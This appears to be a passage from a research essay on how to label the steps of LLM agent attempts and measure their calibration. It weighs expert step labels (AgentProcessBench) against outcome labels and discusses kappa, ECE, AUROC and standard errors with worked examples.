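In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label the kind of steps that Hathidara considers impossible to label. Five models made 1,000 attempts at tasks that involve searching for information, calling software functions or serving customers. Two experts independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps as +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was incorrect or harmful. Later steps that depended on an error also got −1 until the model corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated.

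The experts agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two annotators would reach by chance if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is much more common than the others. Two annotators who each labeled a random 90% of steps correct and the rest wrong would agree 82% of the time without reading any of them. Fan and colleagues' figures imply a chance agreement of about 53%, so the experts achieved 77% of the possible improvement over chance, which is a kappa of 0.77. By a common convention cited in *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), even a kappa of 0.72 counts as "substantial" agreement.

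This is good evidence that step correctness is well defined for such tasks. People can judge the action an agent took even though several actions may be right at once. Mathematics problems also allow many valid next steps, but writing 12 × 5 = 50 is still an error. Likewise, an agent that deletes the wrong file has made a mistake, however many acceptable alternatives it had.

The experts might have agreed less without help. In pilot studies, the more complex tasks produced ambiguous steps and lower agreement, so Fan and colleagues gave the annotators official solutions and labels from three language models. The final labels matched each model's labels on only 67% to 72% of steps, so the experts weren't simply copying them. A separate group relabelled 100 attempts without the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84% of steps, which is still high, but the official solutions may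 have helped this group too.

Agreement may also be lower on other agent tasks. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that an automatic checker agreed with people less on the quality of the process than on the outcome, and attributed this to process being more subjective to judge. Many long attempts have only one annotation, so agreement on them has not been measured. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), where annotators look for the step that caused a failure, this is true of 747 of 1,041 attempts, and each annotation typically took 30 to 40 minutes.

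Eventual success is still a reasonable target for a system deciding whether to hand a task to a person, even though Hathidara goes too far in arguing that step correctness is ill-defined.

### Good steps in failed attempts

Fan and colleagues' labels make it possible to measure how often a step's outcome label differs from an expert's judgement.

| Tasks | Correct steps in failed attempts | Neutral steps in failed attempts | Incorrect steps in successful attempts |
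|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several articles) | 25.5% | 9.9% | 14.0% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 27.1% | 10.2% | 12.4% |
| BFCL (calls to software functions) | 64.3% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 47.3% | 4.7% | 8.0% |

If neutral steps count as correct, the two labels differ on about a third of all steps. Roughly nine in ten of these are acceptable steps in failed attempts. The rest are errors in successful attempts. Theron's judge found such errors in 231 solutions with correct answers.

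Overall, the experts judged about 68% of the steps acceptable, but only 41% belong to successful attempts. An agent that gave every step 68% confidence would be calibrated against the experts' labels but overconfident by 27 percentage points against the outcome labels.

An outcome label depends on everything that happens after the step. Suppose a model correctly writes 12 × 10 = 120, then writes 12 × 5 = 50 and answers 170. The first step is labeled "wrong" because of the mistake in the second. If the model gave the first step 99% confidence, that was appropriate as confidence that the step was valid. It may have been too high as a forecast that the final answer would be correct, but one failure can't show that, because a 99% forecast should fail about once in a hundred times.

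### Calibration that seems to worsen with each step

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, used outcome labels to measure calibration at each step number. Zhao ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K problems and converted the mean token log-probability $\bar\ell$ of each step into a confidence of $\sigma(\bar\ell + 1.5)$. The ECE rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Zhao had no step labels and says the result concerns the prediction of eventual success, not the correctness of each step.

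Even if the increase is read as a result about prediction, it probably doesn't mean the model's confidence gets worse as it writes. A mean log-probability is never above zero, so the formula can't give a confidence above 0.818. All the confidences at the first step were between 0.802 and 0.818. With so little variation, the ECE at that step is the mean confidence minus the share of correct answers, or about 0.816 − 0.630 = 0.186.

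A solution's label is the same at every step, and Zhao reports that the mean confidence hardly changes. The ECE therefore changes mainly because short solutions drop out. All 300 solutions have a first and a second step, and the ECE is 0.186 at both. Only long solutions have an eighth step, where an ECE of 0.312 implies that about half of them are right. Long solutions are wrong more often, probably because they tend to be for harder problems. The eighth-step figure is imprecise because it comes from either 42 or 25 solutions, depending on which of the paper's tables is correct.

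Comparing the same attempts at every stage avoids this problem. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Last Step Matters* with five open models of 27 billion to one trillion parameters, which answered difficult questions, mostly by searching the web, and stated their confidence at every step. The agents succeeded in 30.8% of attempts. Their mean confidence fell from 77.0% halfway through to 65.0% at the end, and the ECE fell from 0.463 to 0.342. Both ECE values almost exactly equal the mean confidence minus the success rate, so the agents were overconfident at practically every level of confidence.

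The AUROC rose from 0.60 halfway through to 0.85 at the end. Li and colleagues attribute the low midpoint value to the agents' frequent changes of direction. In one successful attempt, an agent stated 70% and then 65% confidence while following a line of search that it soon abandoned. Both steps are labeled correct because the attempt succeeded, although the answer came from a different search. If an agent's confidence refers to its current line of search, it can be accurate for that search without predicting the final outcome.

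Agents change direction less often in programming tasks, where their actions alter files and are harder to undo. The three models tested on a set of these tasks had halfway AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. An outcome label is therefore more informative about an early step when later steps build on that step.

### One draw shared by every step

Outcome labels are sound for testing forecasts of success, provided there are enough attempts. Let $q_t$ be the model's own success rate after step $t$. The rest of the attempt is a single rollout from that step, with the model acting as its own completer, so

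$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid h_t] = q_t.$$

One label can be far from $q_t$, because it is always 0 or 1, but the average over many attempts is unbiased.

All the steps in an attempt are labeled by the same final outcome, so one unlucky mistake near the end marks every step as incorrect. Running new rollouts from each step avoids this problem, because bad luck in one step's rollouts doesn't affect the labels of the other steps.

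Suppose a model makes 100 attempts of 20 steps each and succeeds in half of them. Treating the 2,000 step labels as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points for the share of steps labeled correct. But there are only 100 independent outcomes, so the standard error is actually 5 points. A calibration gap of 4 points could therefore easily be chance, though the smaller standard error would make it look like strong evidence of miscalibration.

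Hathidara handles this correctly for the ALFWorld agents by resampling whole tasks to calculate the margins of error. For another set of experiments, on recorded attempts, Hathidara resamples single steps and acknowledges that the resulting margins are too narrow. In one of these experiments, on a simulated online shop, the AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85. That result depends on only about 20 steps from successful attempts, and these steps may come from a few attempts.

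Attempts at the same problem aren't fully independent either, because they share its difficulty. Theron found a very small drop in Qwen's confidence at its first errors, relative to clean solutions. The p-value was 0.012 when each solution counted separately, but 0.059 when Theron first averaged the solutions to each problem.

Averaging outcomes over several attempts makes the labels less noisy. Finlay and colleagues do this for confidence stated before any reasoning, labeling it with the share of attempts at the question that succeed. This share has the same expected value as a single outcome, so averaging mainly removes noise, although they consider a single outcome a mismatched target for this confidence.

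Once the model has written several steps, its average success rate on the whole question is no longer a suitable label. If the model solves a question 70% of the time but succeeds only 10% of the time after a particular false step, the average is 60 percentage points too high for that step. The attempt's own outcome is an unbiased but noisy label, and reducing the noise without adding bias requires new rollouts from the same partial solution.
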